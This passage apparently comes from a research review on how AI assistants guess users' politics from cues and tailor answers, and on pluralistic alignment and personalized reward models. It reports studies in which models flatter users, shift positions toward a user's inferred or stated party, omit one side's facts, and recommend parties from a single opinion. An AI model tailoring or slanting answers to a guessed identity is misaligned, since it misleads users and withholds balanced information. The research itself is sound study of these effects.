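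6. Run the same checks again after each attempt to fix the problem. If the estimates now move less when the clue changes but vary more when nothing has changed, the fix has mostly added noise.

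## What happens when an assistant answers the person it has guessed

A guess about a user's politics matters most once it changes an answer. Suppose an assistant has inferred from the letter about guns that the user opposes a public insurance plan, and the user asks how such a plan would work. The assistant could choose different facts, such as waiting times for surgery instead of the number of people without insurance. It could also describe the same facts in different words, recommend a senator who opposes the plan, or agree more readily when the user complains about the cost. Experiments have found effects of all these kinds, though in most of them the researchers told the model about the user's politics, so it had less to guess.

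### Different facts for different users

*Filter bubbles and affective polarization in user-personalized large language model outputs* (Lazovich, 2023) reports an early test of ChatGPT-3.5, run in June 2023. Lazovich told the model that the user was a Democrat or a Republican and then asked it to describe presidential candidates, senators and news outlets, 100 times each. The prompts did not ask the model to tailor its answers, but it generally described politicians more positively to users from the same party. Its most positive description of Donald Trump, written for a Republican, left out his two impeachments, while its most negative one, written for a Democrat, included them. Those were the extremes among 200 answers, so they are poor evidence of what a typical user would have seen.

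In *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025) came closer to an assistant's real situation by not telling ChatGPT the user's party. They gave ChatGPT, then running GPT-4o, four opinions on guns, abortion, diversity programs and vaccination, through either custom instructions or memory. One persona held the usual Republican positions and another the usual Democratic ones. The researchers then asked eight questions about other subjects in new chats, and asked the same questions from an account with no stored opinions.

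When the Republican persona with custom instructions asked for three things that would improve America, ChatGPT suggested finishing border barriers and enforcing immigration law, though the persona had said nothing about immigration. When the persona asked how to improve the world, ChatGPT again suggested securing borders, along with church programs. It suggested climate action and automatic voter registration to the Democratic persona.

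ChatGPT had filled in the rest of an ideological bundle from four opinions. It may well have been right that this persona would care about the border, but it was also guessing when it left the border out for the Democratic persona. Many people on the left care about secure borders too, as the Pew typology showed.

The study is small, and the researchers asked most questions only once per version, so chance probably explains some of the differences. They measured the overlap between two answers by dividing the number of distinct words the answers shared by the number that appeared in either. Answers from the two Republican versions, which started from the same four opinions, had an average overlap of 0.23, slightly lower than the 0.24 between Republican and Democratic answers. Answers about scientific news and the effects of climate change also differed little between personas.

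A larger study measured how often models leave things out. In *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models to comment on 450 invented news events, each with evidence for a left-leaning and a right-leaning view. Some versions also included a profile of the user's political group, such as "Committed Conservatives", a first-person opinion from the user, or both. A panel of three models, two of them among the 13, judged the comments.

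| What the model knew about the user | Treated one position as the only defensible one | Left out one side's facts or arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 18% | 9% |
| Political group | 30% | 20% |
| Opinion on the issue | 38% | 28% |
| Both | 49% | 39% |

Telling a model only the user's group more than doubled how often it left out one side's case. A user would have trouble noticing the omission, since every sentence in an answer can be accurate even when the main opposing argument is missing. But the model was also told to give an opinion and that the analysis was for this particular user, which encourages tailoring. A user who asks for a plain explanation might get a more balanced answer.

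### When a label counts for more than an opinion

An assistant should give more weight to what a user says about insurance than to what conservatives usually think of it. Some models do the reverse. When a Committed Conservative expressed a left-leaning opinion, two of the models that Fu and colleagues tested, Kimi-K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120B, moved almost 7 points to the right on a scale from −10 to +10. Most models followed the stated opinion. Kimi also tended to argue against users' opinions when it knew nothing else about them, which may partly explain its shift.

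The models that adapted most to a user's group tended to adapt least to a stated opinion, with a rank correlation of −0.76 across the 13 models. A developer who tested only whether a model adapts to stated opinions could therefore pass one that relies heavily on group labels. Such a model could be the worst kind for the gun owner, who could call themselves a conservative, say they want a public plan, and still get an answer written for someone who doesn't.

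Conservative labels also change answers more than progressive ones do. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, gave six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the same survey questions with different introductions. Without an introduction, the models' answers were closer to Democrats' than to Republicans' on 70–77% of 500 partisan questions. That share fell to 14–43% when the asker began "As a conservative Republican" and rose to 85–93% when the asker was a progressive Democrat.

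One explanation is that the models already answer as if the asker leans left. Törnberg and Schimmel had the models pick the answer the asker wanted to hear on 30 of the most partisan questions. The models picked the Democratic answer 75% of the time when the asker had no introduction, 87% when the asker was introduced as a progressive Democrat, and 19% when introduced as a conservative Republican. Models' reports about themselves may not reflect how they produce answers, but the result suggests that mistaking someone for a conservative would change the models' answers more than mistaking them for a progressive.

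A user's wording can signal their politics even when they don't describe themselves. *Framing the Narrative* (Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on contentious topics in the United States, Britain and Australia, swapping only politically loaded terms, such as "undocumented migrants" for "illegal immigrants". This reversed the side a model took in 16.9% of matched pairs for open-weight models and 4.2% for closed ones. The terms don't mean exactly the same thing, so not every reversal was an adjustment to the user.

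In a separate test with 2,700 invented user biographies, Macmillan-Scott and colleagues found that a stated ideology moved answers toward the user's side and had a much larger effect than race, gender, age or education. If deployed assistants behave similarly, telling one "I'm a conservative" would affect its answers far more than the demographic details people often worry about.

### Voting advice from a single opinion

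An assistant that recommends a party on the basis of a few opinions is recommending the party's whole platform, because voters can't take one party's health policy and another's gun policy. Miyazaki and Hall (2026), in *Why Do AI Models Tell Left-Wing Voters to Support the Communist Party?*, tested five models in the last week of Japan's 2026 election. They made 36,300 requests by repeatedly submitting 1,100 distinct voter profiles. Each profile gave a gender, a region and an urban or rural home. All but the control profiles also included one policy opinion, which they described in the prompt as the most important to the voter.

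A single policy opinion usually decided which party a model recommended. Policy opinions changed the chance of a particular recommendation by 50 to 98 percentage points, compared with 0.5 to 7 points for demographic traits. Opposing a constitutional amendment made a model 37 to 98 points more likely to recommend the Japanese Communist Party. But at least two other parties, Reiwa and the Social Democrats, were just as left-leaning on that issue, so the voter's opinion was no reason to recommend one of the three over the others.

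Miyazaki and Hall suspect that the models read too much of the Communist Party's own material. The party's website and newspaper are open to AI systems, while many large newspapers block them, and the models sometimes classified the party newspaper as independent news. Their explanation is plausible, but counting the sites a model cites doesn't show that those sites changed its advice.

Tests in March 2026 showed the same pattern in newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. A careful assistant would have named all the parties that fit, or asked for the user's opinion on a second issue that could distinguish them.

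This mistake differs slightly from guessing a user's other opinions, because the models may have matched the voter to a party on the one issue without considering any others. But a voter who follows the advice also votes for the rest of the party's platform, including positions on taxes and defense that they never mentioned and may reject.

### The case for personalizing anyway

People with different politics often need different answers. A libertarian who wants help with essays shouldn't have to explain libertarianism each time, and someone who has already said that cost is their main worry about public insurance may want an answer that starts there.

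The best evidence for the benefits comes from Germany. Atkinson and Saproza (2026), in *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?*, gave Gemini 3 Flash the views of 6,022 voters on taxes and social services, immigration, and climate policy, along with how important each issue was to them. Gemini recommended a party to each voter, without knowing their age, education or usual party. The researchers then measured how far each party was from the voter on the three issues:

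distance = Σ importance of the issue × |voter's position − party's position|

For just over half of the voters, Gemini chose a party that matched them better than the one they had voted for. It chose the same party for over a third and a worse match for about 12%. The average improvement was larger among people with little interest in politics or less education, who may find it harder to work out where the parties stand.

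This test is fairly easy to do well on because it scores the advice on the same three issues Gemini was given. People also vote on issues the survey left out, so a closer match isn't always a better vote. Gemini's choices were also skewed toward the far-right AfD, which it recommended to 29% of voters. A simple formula using experts' ratings of the parties chose the AfD for about 20%. Most of Gemini's errors put voters on the correct side of politics but in the wrong party.

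Even so, the German study supports using a person's politics when the person has stated them. Gemini had three stated opinions, all on the relevant issues, and the importance of each, so it didn't need information about the kind of person who usually holds them.

Users may also like an assistant that agrees with them. In *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (Eder, Lechner and Jakesch, 2025), 1,000 people in Britain discussed one of five subjects, such as higher taxes on the rich, with GPT-5 for three to five minutes. The researchers told the model which side to argue, so it didn't have to guess the participant's view. People found an assistant on their side more trustworthy, competent, warm and satisfying. The effects were modest. When the assistant argued for a proposal, participants' trust in it correlated at 0.29 with their own support for the proposal,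 so support explained about 8% of the variation in trust.

Every assistant in that experiment took a side, so the participants couldn't compare agreement with neutrality. In *Don't Let AI Choose Your Politics For You*, Andrew Hall, the Stanford researcher who worked on the Japanese study, describes research with Sean Westwood and Justin Grimmer that included neutral answers. Democrats preferred left-leaning answers to right-leaning ones and Republicans preferred the opposite, but both groups liked neutral answers best. Users who seem to prefer agreement may therefore just not want an assistant to argue against them.

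Treating satisfaction as proof that personalization works is risky. In a study by Eder and colleagues, people rated agreeable assistants as more persuasive but changed their opinions more after talking to one that disagreed. Some of that difference could be noise, since people who give an unusually strong answer once tend to give a milder one the next time, whatever they hear in between. But an assistant that people trust because it agrees with them doesn't necessarily inform them any better.

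### Three harms that need different remedies

The most obvious harm is a wrong answer. If the gun owner wants a public plan, the assistant may write them a letter to a senator opposing it, or give them an explanation that leaves out what they would have found most useful. They can correct the letter because they will see which side it takes. The omission is harder to correct because they may not notice it. Better guesses would reduce both problems.

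Better guesses wouldn't stop an assistant from treating someone as a type. Suppose the gun owner does oppose the plan because their brother had trouble getting surgery under a similar one. An answer about liberty and taxes would match their opinion but miss their reason for it, and would treat that opinion as something that comes with owning a gun.

Models can apply a stereotype to a user even when the user has contradicted it. In *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025), Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández simulated 14,000 conversations with three small open models. Some users stated their age, gender, race or social class, then spent six turns on foods, hobbies and other subjects that people associate with a different group, as when a man asks about clothing design. Measurements of the models' internal states indicated that all three sometimes came to represent users as a different gender from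 the one they had stated. The study didn't test politics, but a model could plausibly make the same mistake about a conservative who keeps mentioning public transport and yoga.

Exposing a private trait is a separate harm, and it is worst when the guess is right. Someone who has kept their politics from colleagues may ask an assistant for ideas during a meeting and get a list that starts with border security. Colleagues who see the list could infer the person's politics without reading their chat history. Keeping quiet about politics isn't reliable protection, because earlier tests with Reddit comments found that a model can often identify someone's party from their writing about other subjects.

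Stored notes add to the risk. In Karadal and Keküllüoğlu's study, ChatGPT saved a paragraph about one of the personas after eight messages about abortion. It recorded the user's strong support for abortion rights, their reasons, and their views on how schools should teach the subject. The memory feature was on by default, and Karadal and Keküllüoğlu point to research suggesting that users don't understand how it works. A more accurate or longer note would make this harm worse.

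### Could assistants push people toward the standard package?

Assistants might also make the bundles stronger. Suppose the gun owner has never thought much about public insurance. The assistant guesses that they oppose it, explains it as it would to an opponent, and persuades them to oppose it. The guess now looks correct, and the assistant may store the new opinion and use it for the next guess. A developer who measured only the accuracy of the guesses would see an improvement.

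This is still a hypothesis. None of the experiments above measured whether people's opinions on a range of subjects moved toward their side's usual positions, and other evidence is mixed. In Coppock and Green's experiments, persuasion on one topic hardly spread to others, but pointing out an inconsistency did bring people's views closer together.

Eder and colleagues found that people's opinions moved most when the assistant disagreed with them, and an assistant that guesses a user's opinion wrong will disagree with that user. If the gun owner favors the public plan, for example, they might get the case against it. Users with the most unusual combinations of opinions could therefore face the strongest pull toward the conventional ones.

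An experiment could test this. Researchers would ask people for their opinions on several unrelated subjects, then randomly assign each person one of three assistants to use for a few months. One would guess the user's politics and adapt to the guess, another would use only what that user had said about the subject at hand, and the third would ignore the user's politics. The researchers would ask the same questions at the end and again some weeks later, to see whether any changes lasted.

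If the hypothesis is right, people with the first assistant should move toward their side's usual positions more than the other two groups do, especially on issues where they started out disagreeing with their side. The other groups are needed because random variation in people's answers will make some dissenters appear to move toward their side. If all three groups change equally, the assistant's guessing didn't cause the change.

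The experiment would need to be large. Suppose the real effect on an opinion is 0.1 standard deviations, about the same as the effect of news-style messages in the spending survey that Bang and colleagues used. With a test-retest reliability of 0.56, a single question would need about 1,100 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting that effect at the usual 5% significance level. Averaging over several questions would reduce that number.

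### Neutral answers, memory controls and stated opinions

Giving everyone the same neutral answer avoids most of these harms, and users who want an explanation lose little by it, but a neutral answer is hard to write. In Karadal and Keküllüoğlu's study, ChatGPT's answers to the account with no opinions overlapped more with those for the Democratic personas (0.31 and 0.32) than with those for the Republican ones (0.25 and 0.26). Together with Törnberg and Schimmel's results, this suggests that a model's default answers may already suit one side. A developer could check by asking a factual question three times, once as a conservative, once as a progressive and once with no introduction, and seeing whether the important facts stay the same.

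A neutral answer can also leave out too much. In *AI Is A Shitty Political Advisor* (2026), Hall complains that when a candidate claims to care about affordability, models often repeat the claim without checking the candidate's record. An assistant can take a user's values as given and still say that the evidence contradicts a politician the user likes. It should give users on both sides the same account of that evidence.

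Visible, editable memory mainly helps with privacy. A user who sees "opposes public insurance" in a list of memories can delete it. But deleting it doesn't remove a letter about guns from the conversation, or stop a model from reacting to the words "illegal immigrants" in the next question. Memory can also save views unevenly. ChatGPT saved the Democratic persona's support for diversity programs after one message, right after saving its views on abortion. It still hadn't saved the Republican persona's opposition to those programs after 20 messages, and did so only when the researchers explicitly told it to remember.

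A control over an assistant's inferences would have to change more than its list of memories. Neplenbroek and colleagues did this in their small models by adjusting the internal representation of the user toward the identity the user had stated, which effectively countered the stereotypes. This requires access to a model's internals, so users of commercial assistants would depend on the developer to do it.

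Hall says that voting advice should take the user's values "as declared, not inferred". That rule fits the German results, and it would have kept ChatGPT from adding border security to a conversation about something else. But it should also cover conflicts between a user's declared label and their specific views, because a declared label can mislead as much as an inferred one. If a self-described conservative says they want a public plan, the assistant should go by what they said about the plan.

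One reader objected to Hall that most voters haven't worked out their views clearly enough to declare them. The reader proposed that the assistant accept whatever the user can state, then ask about issues on which the remaining candidates differ. In the Japanese test, such a question could have separated the Communist Party from the others. The user could also say that they have no opinion.

### A menu of perspectives is a menu of bundles

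Hall's other proposal is to let users pick a political perspective openly. He built a prototype that first gives a neutral answer and then offers the same question from several viewpoints, including a libertarian one and a MAGA one. He also sketched versions that show two perspectives side by side, or ask users to choose one before they start. Political groups could write or approve the perspectives themselves, which might keep them from becoming caricatures. (Hall discloses consulting income from companies including Meta.)

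With a menu, users can see the slant and the assistant doesn't have to guess. Users can also read the other side's answer, which they would never see if the assistant personalized its answers without telling them. Hall admits that choosing takes effort and that few people may bother.

The more basic problem is that every item on such a menu is an ideological bundle. Ben, the made-up user who wants generous public insurance and very few gun laws, would have to choose the progressive answer on insurance and the conservative answer on guns. If he picked one perspective at the start, as in one of Hall's versions, it would be wrong for him about half the time. He wouldn't be unusual, since by the earlier estimate only about 18% of people hold stable opinions on the same side of five typical issues. A longer menu would help some of the rest, and one of Hall's readers suggested letting people describe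 their views in their own words.

Organizing the choices by issue would probably be better. After explaining the public plan neutrally, an assistant could offer the strongest case for it, the strongest case against it, or an estimate of how it would affect the user's costs. The gun owner could choose any of these without first deciding what kind of conservative they are, and the assistant wouldn't need to remember the choice when they next asked about taxes.

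### What the rules say about guessing

US federal guidance addresses political slant more directly than it addresses guessing about the user. According to Hall, the Trump administration tells developers not to intentionally build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless these are "prompted by or otherwise readily accessible to the end user". The guidance covers models that federal agencies buy, so it doesn't directly govern what a chatbot tells the public.

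Hall thinks the guidance encourages models to infer what users want, but the sentence he quotes doesn't require them to. A user who asks for the conservative case has prompted it, but if a user asks only how a public plan works, a conservative slant would have to be "readily accessible" to them. An assistant that said "I've assumed you're skeptical of government programs" would arguably meet that standard, while one that adjusted its answer silently would not. But the word "intentionally" leaves a large gap, because models can learn to tailor their answers without any developer intending it, as ChatGPT apparently did in Lazovich's test.

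Miyazaki and Hall note that OpenAI and Anthropic have both publicly committed to political neutrality. But an assistant could treat both parties fairly and still decide from a letter about guns which one the user supports. Anthropic's default of keeping politics out of Claude's memory addresses this problem more directly, but it covers only what is stored. OpenAI has had trouble with guessing what people want. It withdrew an April 2025 update that made GPT-4o flatter users and, by Hall's account, said it would rely less on inferred intent in future training.

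Rules about recommendations haven't worked consistently either. Before the 2024 election, OpenAI said it had told ChatGPT not to recommend candidates even when users asked. Atkinson and Saproza found that the models they tried usually recommended a party if pressed. When Hall asked GPT-5.4 how to vote in a congressional race in Florida, it declined to choose and offered to compare the parties with the values he described. Yet in the Japanese test, where the same model was asked to pick a party, giving it one left-leaning opinion made it more likely to choose the Communists.

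## How pluralistic alignment methods represent individual differences

Developers can also deal with disagreement between users earlier, when they train a model. To do that, they have to represent people as one average person, as members of groups, as positions on a few scales, or as individuals. The choice affects, for example, what an assistant will assume a gun owner thinks about health insurance if they have never mentioned it.

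### Three aims

Sorensen and colleagues describe three ways in which a model could be pluralistic.

An Overton pluralistic model gives the whole range of reasonable answers to a question. (The name comes from the Overton window, the range of policies a society considers acceptable at a given time.) When a user asks about a public insurance plan, the model sets out the main positions, so it doesn't need to guess which one the user holds. Somebody still has to decide which answers are reasonable, and a bad decision leads to false balance. Wu and Bodhwani suggest two checks: the share of the public's views that the answer includes, and the share of views in the answer that the public actually holds. If the public holds four views and a model lists three of them plus two that nobody holds, it scores 75% (three of four) on the first check and 60% (three of five) on the second.

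Recent work has made it easier to build models that present a range of views. An earlier system, Modular Pluralism, combined answers from several community-specific models and needed another model to summarize them. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) trains a single small model to give the range of views directly. An answer can still present views in ideological bundles if it sorts its arguments into "the liberal view" and "the conservative view", as a menu of perspectives does.

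A steerable model answers from a specified perspective, such as a religion, a school of philosophy or a political group. This can require strong assumptions about which preferences go together. To answer a question about insurance as a conservative, a model has to infer conservatives' views on insurance from the label. A narrower description, such as "someone who puts low taxes first", requires less inference. Sorensen and colleagues warn that broad labels can hide differences among the people they describe. A model that changes its answers when given a label also hasn't necessarily become more accurate. Wu and Bodhwani would check whether the new answers are closer to those of real members of the group. Since models exaggerate group differences when they simulate survey respondents, the new answers could easily overstate how much the group differs from others.

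The third aim is distributional, meaning that the model gives each answer as often as some population does. If 60% of Americans favor a policy, 60% of the model's answers favor it. This suits simulated surveys better than an assistant, whose users don't usually want the opinion of a randomly chosen citizen. Developers must also choose which population to match, and the right choice for a product like ChatGPT isn't obvious.

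### Right on every issue, wrong about the combinations

Sorensen and colleagues define distributional pluralism one prompt at a time, so the definition doesn't cover which opinions people tend to hold together. To show why this matters, here are the made-up group of one hundred people from the first section and two models of it.

| | Real people | Model that assumes full bundles | Model that assumes no links |
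|---|---|---|---|
| Defends guns, opposes the plan | 35 | 50 | 25 |
| Defends guns, favors the plan | 15 | 0 | 25 |
| Wants stricter gun laws, opposes the plan | 15 | 0 | 25 |
| Wants stricter gun laws, favors the plan | 35 | 50 | 25 |
| **Total who defend guns** | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| **Total who oppose the plan** | 50 | 50 | 50 |

Both models would get a perfect score if a developer compared them with a survey one question at a time. But the first model contains nobody like the gun owner who wants a public plan. Correcting it would mean moving 30 people to another row, while correcting the model that assumes no links would mean moving 20.

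Williams and colleagues tested OpinionGPT, a Reddit-trained model with a separate adapter (a small set of added weights) for each group. On single questions from the World Values Survey, it came closer to the real answers than persona prompting did for eight of ten groups, but it was worse at reproducing the correlations between answers. When the researchers averaged the questions within 12 broad subjects, the correlations in OpinionGPT's answers bore no resemblance to the real ones (−0.02), while those from persona prompting bore a weak resemblance (0.24). The researchers suggest that separately trained adapters may diverge from one another, whereas persona prompts all use the same model.

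The study sampled the answer to each question separately, so none of its simulated people had a full set of opinions. It proposes having a model answer each question in light of its earlier answers, which would allow a test of individuals. But this could cause the opposite error, making the answers too consistent.

A total can hide errors about groups in the same way. In an example from Wu and Bodhwani, 80% of one group and 20% of an equally large group choose option A. A model that swaps the two groups' percentages still predicts the overall 50% correctly.

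### One model for everyone, or one for each group

The usual reward model treats all raters as one person. It gives each answer a score, r, and the Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula for comparisons, turns the difference in scores into a probability:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Training adjusts a shared model's scores to make the raters' choices between pairs of answers as likely as possible. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) points out that if one user always prefers a formal answer and another always prefers a casual one, the two answers end up with about the same score and the model serves neither user. Where people agree, for instance that an answer should be accurate, a shared model loses nothing. It also doesn't assume that preferences come in bundles, because it makes no guesses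 about individuals.

Making the shared model bigger doesn't reliably help. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests whether reward models can pick the answer that suits a particular user. The 7-billion-parameter InternLM2 model was right between 66% and 75% of the time on the test's three parts, and the 20-billion-parameter version did worse on all three.

Developers can instead train a model or an adapter for each group on its members' writing or ratings. The model then gives answers typical of the group. This can help if the groups differ, but every member gets the same answer, as if they all shared a full bundle of preferences. Smaller groups are more specific, but each has fewer people to learn from.

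### A few numbers per person

Many newer methods give each user their own reward function but build all these functions from the same few parts. *Personalized Alignment Revisited* (2026) treats these methods as one family.

The method in *PAL* (2024) learns a handful of prototypes and describes each user as a mixture of them, such as 60% the first and 40% the second. Answers score well if they are close to the user's mixture. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (2024) uses an encoder, a program that turns a few of the user's past choices into a list of numbers. The reward model takes this list as an extra input. Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, proposed a simpler version:

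reward = w₁ × f₁ + w₂ × f₂ + …

Each f is a feature of the answer, shared by all users, and each w is one user's weight on that feature. Training fits the features and weights together, using everyone's choices. For a new user, the system keeps the features fixed and estimates only the weights. LoRe starts from a pretrained reward model that represents each answer with 4,096 numbers. A separate linear reward function for each user would need 4,096 weights per user, while LoRe with eight features needs eight. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and Mao, 2025) uses the same kind of sum.

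Suppose a system has learned two features. The first measures how detailed an answer is. The second, slant, is positive for answers that defend gun ownership or criticize public insurance, and negative for answers that take the opposite side. One feature covers both issues because raters who liked answers defending gun ownership also tended to like answers criticizing public insurance.

The gun owner has rated only answers about guns, and those ratings produce a weight of 0.5 for detail and 1 for slant. Another user cares more about detail and mildly favors stricter gun laws, with weights of 1 and −0.5. The system can use these weights to score answers about insurance for both users, though neither has rated one.

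| Answer about insurance | Detail | Slant | Reward for the gun owner | Reward for the other user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed case against the plan | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Brief case against the plan | −1 | 1 | 0.5 | −1.5 |
| Detailed case for the plan | 1 | −1 | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| Brief case for the plan | −1 | −1 | −1.5 | −0.5 |

The two detailed answers are 2 points apart for the gun owner, which the Bradley–Terry formula converts to an 88% chance of preferring the case against the plan. The weights are invented, and a well-calibrated system would learn smaller ones, because an opinion on another issue justifies only about 56% confidence by the earlier estimate.

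The system has inferred how much detail and what slant the gun owner wants. It predicts that they will like detailed answers about insurance because they liked detailed answers about guns. Pooling data this way is mostly harmless, since a taste for detail probably carries over between subjects, and the worst outcome is an answer that is too long. The system makes a bundle assumption when it predicts slant, because it infers a view on one policy from a view on another.

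More ratings won't necessarily fix a wrong guess. Suppose the gun owner starts choosing answers that support the public plan. The only way for the system to respond is to lower their weight for slant, which also makes it less sure of their views on guns. No single weight fits both opinions. The system needs either another feature that separates insurance from guns or a term for the user's own departures from the pattern:

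reward = user weights × shared features + the user's own departure on this subject

The last term corresponds to stable personal opinion in Lauderdale and colleagues' model of survey answers. It starts at zero and grows only when the user reveals something about insurance. LoRe has no such term. *Meet Dynamic Individual Preferences* (2026), which takes a similar approach, explicitly assumes that users' preferences vary along only a few dimensions.

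### What personalization adds

Bose and colleagues compared the three methods with a single shared reward model. The table shows how often each predicted which of two answers a user preferred.

| | Simulated users | Reddit summaries | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shared model | 86.4% | 63.7% | 62.5% |
| Variational preference learning | 86.5% | 63.1% | 61.4% |
| PAL | 85.7% | 64.1% | 64.9% |
| LoRe | 93.8% | 66.5% | 71.0% |

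The simulated users are an easy test for LoRe, because each one's preferences were a weighted mixture of ten existing reward models. The Reddit figures come from 40 people who rated summaries of posts. PRISM is the most relevant test for an assistant. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) links ratings from 1,500 people around the world to their individual profiles, and many of their conversations were about values or controversial subjects.

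LoRe's apparent gain of 8.5 points on PRISM has not held up. In *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) found that a bug in LoRe's released code put brackets and quotation marks around the rejected answer but not the preferred one, so a model could identify the preferred answer by its punctuation. Fixing the bug lowered accuracy from about 98% to about 59%, no better than the pretrained reward model. After corresponding with LoRe's developers, they reported that the bug had affected the published figures. Eldagla and colleagues didn't repeat the test on Reddit summaries.

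They then built their own version, which splits each user's weights into a part that everyone shares and a personal part. On Community Alignment, a newer and larger dataset, this version predicted choices about 3 percentage points better than the pretrained reward model. All of that gain came from the shared part, since removing the personal part changed accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point, even among users with more than 200 comparisons each. The personal part added essentially nothing on PRISM either.

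Their method can find strong individual preferences. In a test with invented users who often wanted opposite things, a user's own weights predicted 91% of choices, while a single shared set predicted 52%. When the researchers planted an artificial disagreement between two groups in the PRISM data, accuracy rose from 54% to 83%. But the method could have missed weaker preferences, or preferences that don't follow a small number of shared features. For example, a gun owner's unusual view of insurance would have almost no effect on a few dozen ratings of answers about other things.

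Variational preference learning has a different weakness. Its encoder can give very different kinds of users nearly the same numbers, leaving the system unable to tell them apart, as *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) shows.

The best test with real users also found a small individual gain. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) invited 530 PRISM participants back two years later to talk with four chatbots based on Meta's Llama models. Participants didn't know which chatbot was which. The first was the ordinary model. The second had additional training on everyone's pooled PRISM ratings. The third had similar training but also used a code learned for each person, a weighted mixture of shared parts. The fourth had a written description of the person in its prompt.

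| Chatbot | Rating compared with the ordinary model (0–100 scale) |
|---|---|
| Trained on pooled ratings | +4.3 |
| Trained with a code for each person | +5.8 |
| Prompted with a description | −3.6 |

Most of the improvement came from learning what a diverse group of people liked. Adapting to the individual added about 1.5 points. The trained chatbots also wrote longer answers and flattered people more, and participants rewarded both. When the researchers adjusted for length, the individually adapted chatbot kept a significant advantage over the ordinary one, while the pooled chatbot lost more of its advantage. The extra points from individual adaptation therefore probably reflect some real fit to the person.

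Small differences like this one are hard to find without real users. Kirk and colleagues had GPT-4o simulate each participant and rank the chatbots based on that person's actual conversations. Its top choice matched the participant's 40% of the time, and its overall ranking reversed the participants' top two chatbots.

### A profile in words

A system can also describe a person in ordinary language. In *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 1.5 Pro read some of a person's ratings and write a short description of the values that might explain them. A smaller model, trained on other people's ratings, then used this profile to predict how the person would rate new items.

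The profiles improved predictions on four large datasets, covering opinion surveys, hate speech, toxic conversations and moral judgments. They kept more than 70% of the useful information in the ratings they summarized. They predicted better than demographics, except on the opinion survey, where the demographic details included political affiliation.

People can read a written profile and correct it. The profile can also include an exception, such as "generally conservative, but wants public health insurance", that would be lost if the person were represented by a couple of numbers. Whether it does depends on the model that writes the profile. A short summary presumably describes whatever explains the most ratings, which is usually the general pattern.

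The PRISM-X results show that prompting a chatbot with a profile may not improve its answers, although much of the rating penalty in that study was for short replies. Ratings also depended on what the profile contained, averaging 59 for chatbots given a summary of the person's past conversations and preferences and 52 for those given only demographics.

*From Weights to Words* (2026) gives each numerical dimension of a preference model a name that people can understand. One of its scales for moral dilemmas runs from "Individualistic" to "Collectivist". But a user who could edit only those scales couldn't say that they are individualistic about guns and collectivist about insurance.

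### How many dimensions do people's preferences have?

The answer depends on what people are rating. *From Weights to Words* uses 10 dimensions for moral dilemmas and 15 for chatbot answers, but its model generated these lists, and their lengths don't estimate how many ways people differ.

A few groups seem to capture much of what is predictable about people's political opinions. In the value-profile study, Sorensen and colleagues also sorted people into groups that shared one profile. On an American opinion survey, two groups preserved 51% of the useful information, and eight did about as well as giving everyone their own profile. This is not strong evidence for bundles, because "useful information" here means whatever helped the model predict a person's other answers, which by definition excludes idiosyncratic opinions. Eight groups can match individual profiles because both leave out the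 same personal opinions. In Lauderdale and colleagues' data, even two dimensions explained only 24% of the variation.

Grouping people preserved a much smaller share of the useful information on ValuePrism, a dataset of moral judgments about everyday situations. The researchers weren't sure whether their method had failed to find the right groups or people's moral views are more varied.

*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) found more than one pattern in human answers to the Moral Machine, an online experiment about whom a self-driving car should spare. A preference for protecting vulnerable people accounted for 59% of the choices, and one for protecting high-status people accounted for 26%. A single average ranking would hide the second pattern. These percentages are shares of choices, so they don't mean that 26% of people belong to a status-protecting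 type.

Ratings of chatbot answers are mostly about style. In Eldagla and colleagues' results, the shared direction lined up with qualities such as confidence, fluency and formatting. Participants in PRISM-X gave higher ratings to specific, flattering and friendly answers, and whether a chatbot took clear positions made no difference. These preferences can also last. When Kirk and colleagues showed participants what they had written two years earlier about how an AI should behave, 92% said it still reflected their preferences. Developers can't infer from these findings how political opinions combine, since people who all like clear answers can still disagree about public insurance. People with the same politics may also want answers of very different lengths.

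Datasets can also miss political or moral differences because the answers raters choose between are too similar. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli et al., 2025) gives the example of a user struggling with a loss. Some people would want a reply that affirms their faith, and others would want a secular one. If a model produces only secular replies, raters can't show that they wanted one that affirms their faith.

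Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants chose among answers written to differ on two dimensions, traditional versus secular values and economic security versus self-expression. Most people's average choices were near the middle, but substantial numbers in every country fell into each of the four combinations. Zhang and colleagues also tested 21 language models in English. Nearly all the models gave secular, self-expressive answers, which matched only 41% of people's preferences.

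PRISM's answers had this problem because they came from 21 models sampled in the ordinary way. Zhang and colleagues found that standard training methods couldn't learn either dimension from them, even when a GPT-4o judge consistently chose the answer closest to a given value. They solved this by asking one model to write four answers at once that "represent diverse values". The share of sets with at least one traditional answer rose from 15% to 60%, and the judge preferred models trained on the new answers to the original models about 70–90% of the time, up from about half.

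They used this technique to build Community Alignment, which has 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 people. The typical participant made 67 comparisons, compared with 19 in PRISM. Eldagla and colleagues found no individual gain on Community Alignment either, so similar answers can't fully explain their result on PRISM. But Community Alignment used the technique only for the first answers in each conversation, and many of its conversations are about everyday topics.

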